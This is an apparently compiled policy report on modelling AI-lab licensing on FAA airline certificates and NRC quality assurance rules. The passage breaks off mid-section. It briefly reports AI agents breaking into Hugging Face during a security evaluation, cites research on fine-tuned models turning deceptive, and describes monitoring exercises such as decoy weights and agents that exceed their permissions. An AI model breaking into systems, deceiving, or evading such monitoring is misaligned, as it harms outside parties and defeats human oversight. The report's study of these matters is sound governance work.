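# Air carrier certificates and nuclear quality assurance programs as models for licensing AI labs

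## Two ways of licensing an organization, and why they are proposed for AI labs

In the United States, a company needs an air carrier certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to operate as an airline. A company must have a nuclear quality assurance (QA) program, a set of planned controls and checks, before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) will license it to build or run a reactor. Both regimes judge how a company works as well as what it flies or builds. Some researchers, lawmakers and technology executives now look to aviation and nuclear power for ways to regulate AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (called "frontier developers" in statutes).

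Aviation and nuclear power both license people, machines and organizations separately. The FAA issues personal certificates to pilots, type certificates for aircraft designs, production certificates for factories, and an airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft. A company needs a separate air carrier certificate to sell tickets. The NRC licenses the people who operate a reactor's controls, can certify a reactor design, and issues a separate license to the company that builds or runs the plant. This section is about organization-level licenses, which let a company carry on an activity if its managers meet conditions on how they run it.

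### Airlines: Parts 119, 121 and 5

Three parts of Title 14 of the federal regulations make up the airline regime. Part 119, which the FAA issued in 1995, determines which companies need a certificate and which operating rules they must follow. The certificate comes with operations specifications, which list what the airline may do, with which aircraft and under which limits. Part 121 contains the operating rules for scheduled airlines and other large carriers, such as those on crew training, dispatch and maintenance. Smaller commuter and charter operators come under Part 135. Part 5 requires a safety management system (SMS), an organization-wide process for finding hazards, controlling risk and checking that the controls work.

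Part 5 is by far the newest of the three. After a Colgan Air turboprop crashed near Buffalo in 2009 and killed 50 people, Congress ordered the FAA to write an SMS rule for airlines, which the FAA published in January 2015. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, Congress told the FAA to extend the rule to manufacturers. The FAA did so in April 2024, and also added commuter, charter and air tour operators. The current text in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Safety Management Systems*, required airlines to update their systems by May 2025. It gives existing manufacturers and the smaller operators until May 28, 2027, so as of December 2026 the extended rule does not yet fully bind them.

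The text defines a hazard as a condition or object that could foreseeably cause or contribute to an incident or accident. Risk combines the predicted severity and the likelihood of a hazard's effects. On these definitions rest four components:

- a safety policy, which sets safety objectives and commits resources to them, and which the accountable executive must sign (this is the one person who has final authority over the certificated operations and answers for their safety);
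- safety risk management, the analysis of a new or changed system for hazards before the company uses it;
- safety assurance, the monitoring of operations to see whether the risk controls work;
- safety promotion, meaning training and communication about safety.

An airline that adds flights to a mountain airport, for example, describes the new operation, including the people, equipment and procedures involved, looks for hazards in it, and judges their risk. If it decides that crews need extra training, it must consider whether that would make the risk acceptable before introducing the training. Once flights begin, the airline monitors them as part of safety assurance, and it must repeat the analysis if it finds a failing control or a new hazard.

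Under Part 5, each company defines its own process for deciding which risks are acceptable, suited to its size and complexity. The rule doesn't list hazards or set a numerical limit on risk. This freedom matters less in aviation than it would elsewhere, because detailed operating rules and aircraft design standards also apply.

### Nuclear plants: the NRC license and Appendix B

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires a company to have a federal license to build or operate a nuclear plant. Traditionally, the company gets a construction permit and then an operating license, but a newer combined license covers both. A company that holds any of these is called the licensee.

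In June 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, published the quality requirements that became Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, *Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants*. An applicant for a construction permit must describe its QA program in its preliminary safety analysis report, and an applicant for an operating license must describe the managerial and administrative controls it will use to run the plant safely. The regulator therefore examines the company's management arrangements before the plant exists. In Appendix B, quality assurance means all the planned, systematic work that a company must do before anyone can have "adequate confidence" that each part of the plant will do its job. As the text stood in August 2026, after an amendment that March, it had these 18 criteria:

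| No. | Criterion | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| I | Organization | Keep responsibility for the program and give quality staff independence from cost and schedule |
| II | Quality assurance program | Run a written program throughout plant life and train staff for it |
| III | Design control | Translate requirements correctly into specifications and have someone other than the designer verify them |
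| IV | Procurement document control | Write quality requirements into purchasing documents |
| V | Instructions, procedures, and drawings | Work to written instructions that include acceptance criteria |
| VI | Document control | Review and approve documents and their changes, and get them to where the work happens |
| VII | Control of purchased material, equipment, and services | Check that purchases conform, with evidence on site before use |
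| VIII | Identification and control of materials, parts, and components | Keep every item traceable |
| IX | Control of special processes | Use qualified people and procedures for work such as welding |
| X | Inspection | Have people inspect work that they did not do themselves |
| XI | Test control | Test to written procedures and limits, and evaluate the results |
| XII | Control of measuring and test equipment | Calibrate instruments at set intervals |
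| XIII | Handling, storage and shipping | Prevent damage and deterioration |
| XIV | Inspection, test, and operating status | Mark which items have passed their checks and what is in service |
| XV | Nonconforming materials, parts, or components | Keep items that fail requirements out of inadvertent use |
| XVI | Corrective action | Correct faults promptly; for significant ones, find the cause and prevent a repeat |
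| XVII | Quality assurance records | Keep retrievable evidence of the work |
| XVIII | Audits | Audit the whole program, using people with no direct responsibility for the area |

The criteria apply to work on the parts of a plant that prevent or limit accidents, and under criterion II a company can scale its controls to each item's importance for safety. A few criteria, such as the rule on welding, are specific to heavy industry. Most describe how any company might keep control of complicated work, so they seem like they could also apply to AI labs.

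A QA program gives confidence that the work matches the specification, but it offers much less protection when the specification is wrong. For a reactor, other NRC rules and the license application supply the design requirements that people check the work against. No regulator has an equivalent specification for a safe AI model. An SMS depends less on a specification because it starts with a search for hazards that may not be written down anywhere, but it relies more on the company's judgment.

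### What an AI lab does

An AI lab does work that aviation and nuclear law usually split among several companies. It designs and trains a model, much as a manufacturer designs and builds an aircraft. It tests the model and then, in most cases, runs it on servers it controls and sells access, so, like an airline, it is responsible for daily operation. It also stores the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model, and uses the model in its own work, often before any public release. This internal deployment is more like running a nuclear plant, because the hazard is present on the company's own systems whether or not anyone buys access.

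In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), calls this the most notable of the breaches that preceded tougher federal enforcement. If a lab needed approval only to release a model, that approval would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

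Combining the roles of builder and operator also removes a check. An airline has its own reasons to refuse a faulty aircraft, and Appendix B requires a nuclear licensee to examine what its suppliers deliver. In an AI lab, the team that trains the model hands it to colleagues who work for the same chief executive and may share the same launch date. A regulator that wants the operator to be independent of the builder will have to require that independence inside the company or bring in someone from outside.

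### The case for regulating the developer

Aviation law had airlines to regulate from the start, but people still disagree about what AI law should regulate. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for regulating the company rather than individual models or their uses. Dean Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.

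Their first argument against regulating models is that it is hard to decide which ones to cover. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That month OpenAI released o1, a model that performs better the more computation it uses to answer, and a smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Counting the operations is also difficult, because a regulator must decide whether to include the computation that generates synthetic training data, or a failed run that engineers restart from an earlier point. Lawmakers could instead cover models that show dangerous behavior, but then a lab would have a reason to avoid looking for it.

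The argument most relevant to licensing is that some hazards don't come from any single model. A lab might guard an algorithmic secret badly and lose it to a foreign government, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal body meant to prevent both. It might also use a powerful model internally to trade on financial markets, where the danger would depend partly on the lab's other systems and staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with banking, where a lapse in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug already on the market rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later.

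They think regulating uses works no better, because a user can seldom detect a dangerous tendency that arose in training. They also expect it to burden far more people. Under HB 1709, a bill Texas lawmakers considered in 2025, a small business might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media.

They propose a trigger based on the company's spending. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative. A company could try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and banking regulators have long experience with such attempts, and with so few companies at the frontier, one would probably be obvious.

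A harder objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies well below any such threshold. If a cheap model can help someone build a biological weapon, a regime for the largest labs won't cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and say they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier. They reply only that the leading labs will still pose distinctive risks, so regulating them remains necessary even where it isn't enough.

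That reply seems right for some hazards. Theft of the most capable weights, misuse of an unreleased model by insiders and loss of control during training arise mainly at the leading labs, where a license could address them. The aviation precedent offers limited reassurance about other hazards. The FAA extended Part 5 to small operators nine years after the airline rule, and excused single-pilot companies from some of the requirements. It could extend the rule because a charter company has aircraft, pilots and a place of business, whereas a copy of a model's weights can run on rented servers almost anywhere.

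The paper also does not recommend a license. It leaves open what the rules should require, which could range from simple disclosure to the site licenses, continuous inspection and operator training used in nuclear regulation. Someone could accept its whole argument for regulating companies and still prefer lighter rules, such as disclosure.

### Who has invoked aviation and nuclear power

*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, recalls that OpenAI openly advocated licenses for powerful models in 2023. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, supported the aviation comparison in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that AI at its current stage is best compared to cars, airplanes or drugs, and that its regulation should follow agencies like the FAA. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test models above a computing threshold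 for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. He adds that the most powerful systems may come to resemble weaponizable nuclear materials, and that stricter measures might then be necessary.

Neither of Amodei's comparisons quite fits an organization-level license. He likens models to airplanes, so his proposal is closer to a type certificate than to an air carrier certificate. His nuclear analogy concerns weapons materials, which governments control differently from the management of a power station.

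The legislative framework that his company published with the essay comes closer. Anthropic (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each developer would have to name the corporate officer primarily accountable for its safety framework, meaning its own published rules on which risks it tests for and how it responds to them. It would also have to certify its compliance every year and publish a risk report at least every six months, taking account of models in internal use. Much of this resembles what is required of an airline and its accountable executive. Unlike an airline, though, a lab would need no permission to start work, and an agency would act after a violation.

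Even so, the proposal goes further than OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that the evaluator in that blueprint cannot block a deployment.

Critics often question the motives behind such proposals. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted fresh accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for a "moat" against competitors, according to Baker Botts. The worry is fair, but a high spending threshold eases it by placing the burden on the largest companies and sparing most newcomers. The threshold could still discourage a mid-sized company from growing past it.

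### AI rules in force or enacted by December 2026

No jurisdiction on this list requires an AI lab to hold a license comparable to an airline's or a nuclear operator's, but several now place duties on the company.

- European Union, AI Act and Code of Practice: the Act became law in 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Code, which companies may sign voluntarily, offers a way to show compliance. CSIS finds that the EU regime covers more models and more kinds of harm than any US state law.
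- California SB 53: in force since January 2026. It requires frontier labs to maintain and publish safety frameworks and to protect whistleblowers, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* summarizes it.
- California SB 813 and AB 1405: bills introduced in 2025, on private bodies to certify AI and on the enrollment of AI auditors. Neither is among the enacted frontier laws that CSIS compared up to June 2026.
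- Illinois SB 315: enacted in 2026, with effect from the start of 2027. Its duties resemble California's, with independent audits added.
- New York RAISE Act: Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text on March 27, 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state opened its registration portal in November 2026.
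- White House Accord on Super Intelligence: six technology companies signed it on September 29, 2026. It is voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism.

The accord's signatories have since set some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on December 3 they agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and to aim for a first compliance review by an independent board committee by January 31, 2027.

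Congress has passed no statute that overrides the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement among the federal attempts to override them so far. Under the leading bill in the House, *The Frontier Act* (2026), licensed assessors would review a very large developer's safety framework and governance. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the bill's two sponsors is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. Democrats will control both chambers from January.

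New York's RAISE Act is a compromise between regulating models and regulating companies. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and places heavier duties on those whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains. Those duties include regularly summarizing the catastrophic risks from a lab's internal use of its models, which rules on releasing models would not cover. Because the heavier duties depend on revenue, a lab that spends billions on research but sells very little would escape them, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it.

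The advocacy group ARI argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. That is too strong for the EU AI Act, which requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it is a reasonable criticism of the American state laws, which mostly require a lab to write and disclose its own framework. The FAA and the NRC, by contrast, can find a company's system deficient.

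### Three questions for every requirement

Whether a requirement from aviation or nuclear power would work at an AI lab depends on three questions.

1. Does it control a hazard that AI labs have?
2. Can labs produce the evidence it asks for?
3. Can an outsider check compliance?

The hazard a rule addresses matters more than the rule's wording. Appendix B's criterion on storage and shipping guards against damage and decay. Model weights do not deteriorate, but they can be copied, so a lab needs protection against theft and would gain little from the criterion as written. The criterion on measuring equipment may be relevant despite appearances, because labs judge their models by tests, and a test that misses a dangerous capability misleads its users much as a badly calibrated gauge does.

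Evidence about risk is harder for a lab to provide. Part 5 requires a company to estimate how severe and how likely a hazard's effects would be. Airlines can base these estimates on a very large number of flights and decades of incident reports. A lab has little or no such record for the catastrophes that most concern regulators, and Anthropic itself describes the evaluation of frontier AI as a young discipline. A lab can easily provide other kinds of evidence, such as records of who ran a test, on which version of a model, and who approved the result.

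Checking compliance requires access to information and qualified inspectors. An airline must give the FAA, on request, all the information needed to show that its safety management system meets the rule, and a nuclear licensee's inspection records must identify the inspector and the result. An outside inspector at an AI lab would need comparable access to unreleased models and internal test results, which labs have commercial and security reasons to keep private. Qualified people are also scarce, and Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that a mature system of independent evaluators does not yet exist. Until one does, a regulator may be able to confirm that a lab has a procedure but not judge whether it works.

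## Granting, limiting and withdrawing the license

An airline must convince the FAA that it can run its operation before carrying paying passengers, and the FAA can later limit or withdraw its permission. The NRC has similar powers over nuclear licensees. AI labs write their own safety frameworks and can change them without anyone's approval, although several proposals in Congress would let the federal government halt a lab's work.

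### How a new airline gets its certificate

The FAA's *Introduction to Certification* divides the process into five phases, with three gates that the applicant has to pass along the way:

1. Pre-application: the company asks for a formal application meeting, and FAA certification staff brief the FAA office that will later supervise the airline.
2. Formal application: the company submits its documents, and an FAA team decides whether to accept them.
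3. Design assessment: the FAA examines the company's planned systems, including its process for safety risk management.
4. Performance assessment: inspectors watch the company at work, including on proving flights.
5. Administrative functions: the FAA issues the certificate and the operations specifications.

Under the FAA's *Part 119* (1995), a company must apply at least 90 days before it plans to start flying. It also needs separate economic authority from the Department of Transportation.

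Part 121 requires an airline to write a manual for its flight, ground and management staff. The applicant submits the manual with its maintenance procedures, its training programs, the résumés of its senior managers, and a compliance statement explaining how it will meet each regulation. Inspectors compare these documents with the rules during the design assessment, then check during the performance assessment whether the staff do what the documents describe.

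Proving flights are the main test of performance. *Aircraft proving tests*, in the government's online edition of the regulations (the eCFR), requires an airline to fly at least 50 hours for each type of airplane in each kind of operation it plans, unless the FAA agrees otherwise. If no airline has yet proven the type in that kind of operation, the minimum is 100 hours. The FAA can reduce the 100 hours if the airline shows enough proficiency, but at least 10 hours must be at night. The airline may carry cargo on these flights with approval, but no ordinary passengers. An airline that later fits a different type of engine, or changes an airplane in a way that materially affects how it flies, must fly another 50 hours.

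The FAA can refuse an applicant that is not properly equipped or cannot operate safely. It can also refuse a company if a key manager or major owner helped cause the revocation of another airline's certificate. This makes it harder for the people behind a bad airline to close it and open another.

### Operations specifications

The certificate itself contains little more than the airline's name, its main base, a number and a date. Most of the detailed permissions are in the operations specifications. For a scheduled airline, § 119.49 requires them to include:

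- the type, registration and serial number of each aircraft;
- each regular and alternate airport;
- the kinds of operations, routes and areas that the FAA has authorized;
- time limits for inspecting and overhauling aircraft and their equipment;
- whether the airline may carry hazardous materials;
- any exemption from the regulations;
- anything else the FAA considers necessary.

An airline may use only the aircraft and airports on its list, although the FAA can let the airline keep the current list itself. The airline must also tell its employees which provisions apply to their duties.

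The FAA can amend an airline's specifications to remove one airport or aircraft type from its permissions and leave the rest of the business running. An airline that wants an amendment must normally apply 15 days ahead, or 90 days ahead for bigger changes such as a merger, a new kind of operation or an aircraft not yet proven in airline service. If the FAA wants the amendment, it gives the airline at least seven days to comment, and the change takes effect at least 30 days after notice. In an emergency, the FAA can make the amendment effective on the day the airline receives it.

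### Suspension, revocation and appeal

Section 44709 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code lets the FAA amend, suspend or revoke any part of a certificate if it decides, after an investigation, that safety and the public interest require it. FAA lawyers normally send the airline a notice of the charges first. According to the eCFR's *Certificate actions appealable to the National Transportation Safety Board*, the airline then has 15 days to surrender the certificate, answer in writing, ask for an informal conference, or ask for an order that it can appeal.

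Appeals go to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA and also investigates accidents. The FAA's order has no effect while the Board considers the appeal. The Board can hold its own hearing, need not accept the FAA's findings of fact, and can replace a suspension or revocation with a fine.

If the FAA advises the Board that safety requires immediate action, its emergency order takes effect at once, before any appeal. The airline has 48 hours to ask the Board to review whether an emergency exists, and the Board has five days to answer. According to the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*, the airline has 10 days to appeal against the order itself and must surrender its certificate in the meantime. The Board must decide the appeal within 60 days of filing, and the losing side can go to a federal court.

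Congress added the emergency review in April 2000. AVweb, an aviation news site, reported that none of the 24 applicants in the first six months persuaded the Board to suspend an order. The sample is small and old, but it suggests the Board rarely overruled the FAA on urgency. The threat of an order can also be enough to ground an airline, as when ValuJet agreed to stop flying in June 1996, about five weeks after a fatal crash.

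### The nuclear rule against reducing commitments

Once it has a nuclear license, a company must carry out the QA program it described in its application. The NRC's *Conditions of licenses* makes this a condition of every license, even if the license does not mention it.

Section 50.54(a) also controls changes to the quality assurance program. A licensee can change its program without NRC approval if the change does not reduce the commitments that the NRC accepted. To reduce those commitments, the licensee must send the NRC the new text, the reason for the change, and its basis for believing that the program still satisfies Appendix B. It can make the change once the NRC accepts it, or after 60 days if the NRC has not objected.

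A rule that requires approval before a plant operator reduces its quality assurance commitments can catch trivial edits. In 1999 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) named six kinds of change that no longer count as reductions, such as using generic job titles. It kept the basic rule in Part 53, its newer regulations for commercial reactors, according to the eCFR in 2026. The NRC can also suspend or revoke a license by order, effective immediately if public health or safety requires it.

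### When a lab rewrites its own framework

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It consisted of if-then commitments that required Anthropic to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help make biological weapons. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy also included a commitment to pause.

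Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause. The new version separates the measures Anthropic will take regardless of what its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. A public roadmap now lists Anthropic's safety goals, which the company calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" targets. Anthropic also promises a risk report every three to six months, which outside experts must review in some circumstances.

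Anthropic (2026) said it made the change partly because risk was hard to measure. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic added that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. It could have defined those safeguards to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

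A regulator would have just as much trouble with the measurement problem. But the difficulty of acting alone is an argument for a license. According to Semafor, an executive said it made little sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors raced ahead. A rule binding every leading lab would address much of that concern, at least among companies subject to US law.

Anthropic's online version history (2026) lists eight versions of the policy up to May 2026. The October 2024 version extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, after Anthropic had finished one set three days late. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter level of safeguards, the company removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard had to cover. Other changes made the policy stricter. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a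 body meant to represent the public interest in its governance, the power to approve outside reviewers. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this record. ARI claims that all three leading developers have walked back or worked around their commitments.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Under a rule like § 50.54(a), Anthropic would probably have needed permission to drop the pause pledge, lengthen the evaluation interval or narrow the security standard. It would not have needed permission to give the trust more power.

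Copying the rule by itself could backfire, because a lab that cannot easily withdraw a promise has a reason to promise less. The NRC avoids much of this problem because Appendix B sets minimum requirements for a licensee's program, and an AI regulator would need a minimum standard too.

### What a lab's operations specifications could list

In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) considers separate licenses for computing hardware, training and deployment. He warns that rules on deployment alone could miss the theft of a model from an insecure computing cluster during training. A regulator could instead give each company one license, with operations specifications that list each activity separately, as an airline's do.

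| Activity | Limits the specifications could list | Evidence from the lab | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing with tool access | Site and computing budget; permitted tools; internet access; who can stop the run | Network settings, tool-use logs, responses to alarms | Try to get past the network controls; compare logs with the cloud provider's records |
| Internal deployment | Model version; teams and systems that may use it; number of copies; whether it may edit training code | Access lists, permissions, records of agents' work | Examine a random sample of tasks with access close to an employee's |
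| Public release | Products, user groups and safeguards; whether the lab may publish the weights | Test results, safeguard failures, incident reports | Buy access and test the safeguards |

The specifications would cover hazards that labs have. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face started during an internal evaluation of agents, so an entry on testing with tool access would have applied to it. Labs could produce most of this evidence, since access lists and network logs are ordinary business records. It would be far easier for an outsider to check whether a training system could reach the internet than whether the model was safe.

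The list of aircraft is harder to copy. An airplane keeps its serial number for decades, while a lab produces many versions of a model during a single training run. The specifications could identify a family of models and set limits for all of them, and the lab could keep the current list of versions itself.

A license might require notice for routine updates and full approval for new activities, but someone would have to decide which updates were routine. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) cites research finding that training models to write insecure code sometimes made them malicious and deceptive in unrelated contexts. A small change to a model can therefore matter as much as a new engine on an airplane. A safer rule might require the lab to repeat its main safety tests after any further training, even if the lab did not need new approval.

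### A proving period for a lab

Proving flights show whether an airline's staff can carry out their procedures, but they give little evidence of how often the airline will crash. If every hour carried the same independent chance of a serious failure, 50 hours without one would show with 95% confidence only that the chance was below about 6% an hour (1 − 0.05^(1/50)), a rate far too high for any airline to operate. The FAA relies on aircraft certification and operating rules for further assurance of safety.

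A proving period at a lab would have the same limit, so it should test the organization. Inspectors could watch the lab operate a less capable model under all the rules for a stronger one. They could order an unannounced halt to a training run and time the response. They could also plant decoy weights and see whether the security team notices an attempt to copy them, or introduce an agent that exceeds its permissions and see whether monitoring catches it. The lab would then repeat some of these exercises with the new model before giving it wider access.

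The results of a proving period would be less reassuring for an AI lab than for an airline. An agent with internet access can harm outsiders during a test, so early exercises would have to run on isolated systems. A model, unlike an airplane, may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. The proving period would therefore give better evidence of a lab's ability to detect and stop bad behavior than of how often a model behaves badly.

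### Phasing in existing labs

The FAA had to bring working airlines under its safety management system (SMS) rule without grounding them. The rule took effect in March 2015, and airlines had until September to submit an implementation plan, which could include their existing safety programs. The FAA had to approve the plans by March 2016, and the airlines had to have complete systems by March 2018.

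If Congress copied this timetable in a law that took effect in January 2028, labs would submit plans by July 2028 and comply fully by January 2031. That seems too slow, because airlines already held certificates and followed Part 121 during their three years, whereas labs would have no license when the period began. Anthropic made the first major revision to its original policy after only 13 months.

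A shorter version would give every existing lab a provisional license covering what it already does. Labs could submit operations specifications within six months, because much of the content would be factual. They could have longer to build a full SMS, which takes more work. In the meantime, labs would need approval for any new kind of activity, and the regulator could issue emergency orders from the first day.

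### Who could stop a lab, and how fast

The federal government has already intervened without a licensing law. In June 2026 it effectively limited how Anthropic could deploy its Mythos-class models, and it asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme and wants a clearly defined procedure for such decisions.

Several proposals would create a formal power:

- Representative Pramila Jayapal published her National AI Charter Act as a framework in October 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that she has not yet turned it into a bill.
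- Anthropic has shared a private draft with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).
- Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating a Senate bill. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, noted in September that they had published no text.
- Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, in July. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes its terms.
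- The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is also before the House, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) sets out its emergency power. The rewrite that one of its sponsors is preparing had not appeared as bill text by November 26.

| Proposal | Who could stop the lab | What they could stop | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayapal's charter framework | Federal safety inspectors; Congress decides whether companies worth $1 billion or more may operate | AI systems, through a shutdown mechanism; release of high-risk systems | On an inspector's direct order; charters need renewal every 10 years |
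| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge in Washington, D.C., at the Commerce Department's request | Release or use of a model | After the judge agrees |
| Senate draft | The federal government, with the extent of its power still under discussion | Release of certain advanced models | Before release; the company could go to court |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials | Covered systems offered to outside customers | After a covered incident, which the company has 15 days to report |
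| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | Development, deployment or internal use of a model | By emergency order, on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk" |

Only Jayapal's framework fully licenses the organization, because a company would need permission to exist as an AI business. It is also the least developed, since it does not define "AI company". Asking Congress to approve each large company would be slow and political, and a review every 10 years is far too infrequent to supervise a lab. The inspectors' power to trigger a shutdown would matter much more in a crisis.

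The FRONTIER Act comes closest to the FAA's emergency order and would cover models that a lab has not released. Sponsors introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others. It covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and, for an operator that sells access, earned at least $500 million in the previous year. A company that defied an emergency order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day, which might not deter the richest labs for long.

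Anthropic's draft would require the government to get a court order before halting a model. According to Baker Botts, the government would have to show a foreseeable risk that the model would soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Outside evaluators would report imminent risks within 72 hours, but only Commerce could ask for a halt. Court review protects companies from arbitrary orders. Judges can act quickly, but Commerce would still have to assemble technical evidence while the model kept running. The FAA, by contrast, can stop an airline first and defend the decision afterwards. Baker Botts observes that no disclosed incident has caused harm on this scale, but a near miss could still meet the test because it concerns future risk.

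Others would create a new agency. Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, wants one that can write rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders, but says it is "not clear" whether the agency should license labs. He would prefer a five-member commission independent of the president, but doubts that the Supreme Court would allow that independence. Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban models capable of improving themselves until federal guardrails exist, and would impose criminal penalties on employees who deploy unauthorized systems. Crowell & Moring's summary of the act mentions no commission. Khanna also co-sponsored a bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists.

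### The First Amendment objection

Courts could also strike down a requirement to get a license before developing models. They have treated some software as speech, and they are suspicious of any law that makes people get permission before they speak, which lawyers call a prior restraint. In the 1990s a federal court agreed with Daniel Bernstein that export licensing rules restricted his freedom to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. That decision doesn't bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

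Mark and Scher reply that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used in training, because engineers write and discuss them in readable code, but probably doesn't protect the weights, which are long lists of numbers that instruct a machine. Critics answer that a language model's function is to produce expression, so its functional and expressive parts can't be separated. Mark and Scher accept that the text people create with a model is probably protected speech. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, but the two take the objection seriously and advise lawmakers to assume strong protection.

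Even if the First Amendment applies, they think a licensing scheme can survive if it has clear standards, prompt decisions, court review, and a requirement that the government justify any refusal. The deadlines and court review in the FAA's process for withdrawing certificates would help. The process for granting them would need to change, because an airline has to satisfy the FAA before it can start operating, whereas an AI regulator would have to justify refusing a license. A charter that depended on a vote in Congress would be especially vulnerable, since legislators need not follow any fixed standard or deadline.

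How closely courts would scrutinize a license would depend on what it examined. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny, a moderate standard, to laws that regulate speech without regard to its content. Laws aimed at particular content face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. Testing whether a model gives instructions for biological weapons might count as regulating content. Mark and Scher believe such a test could still survive strict scrutiny. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on support for terrorist groups without requiring proof of an imminent attack. They concede that some judges may find the risk of losing control of an AI system too abstract.

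Mandatory tests might also lead labs to train models in ways that change what they say about unrelated subjects. Mark and Scher answer that better understanding of the models could reduce these side effects, but that depends on future research and would not help a regulator in court today. A license based on network security, staff permissions and incident reporting would be easier to defend than a decision to block a release because of a model's answers, since the license conditions would apply whatever the model says.

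## Accountable managers and independent safety staff

Aviation and nuclear law both regulate who runs a company and whom its safety staff report to. Rules of this kind do not depend on the content of a model's output. An airline must name one executive who is accountable for safety and must fill five senior posts. A nuclear licensee must give its QA staff enough independence to resist managers worried about cost or delay.

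### The accountable executive

An airline cannot give the title of accountable executive to a junior safety manager. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 5—Safety Management Systems*, the person must:

- have final authority over the operations that the certificate allows;
- control the money those operations need;
- control the staff they need;
- keep ultimate responsibility for their safety performance.

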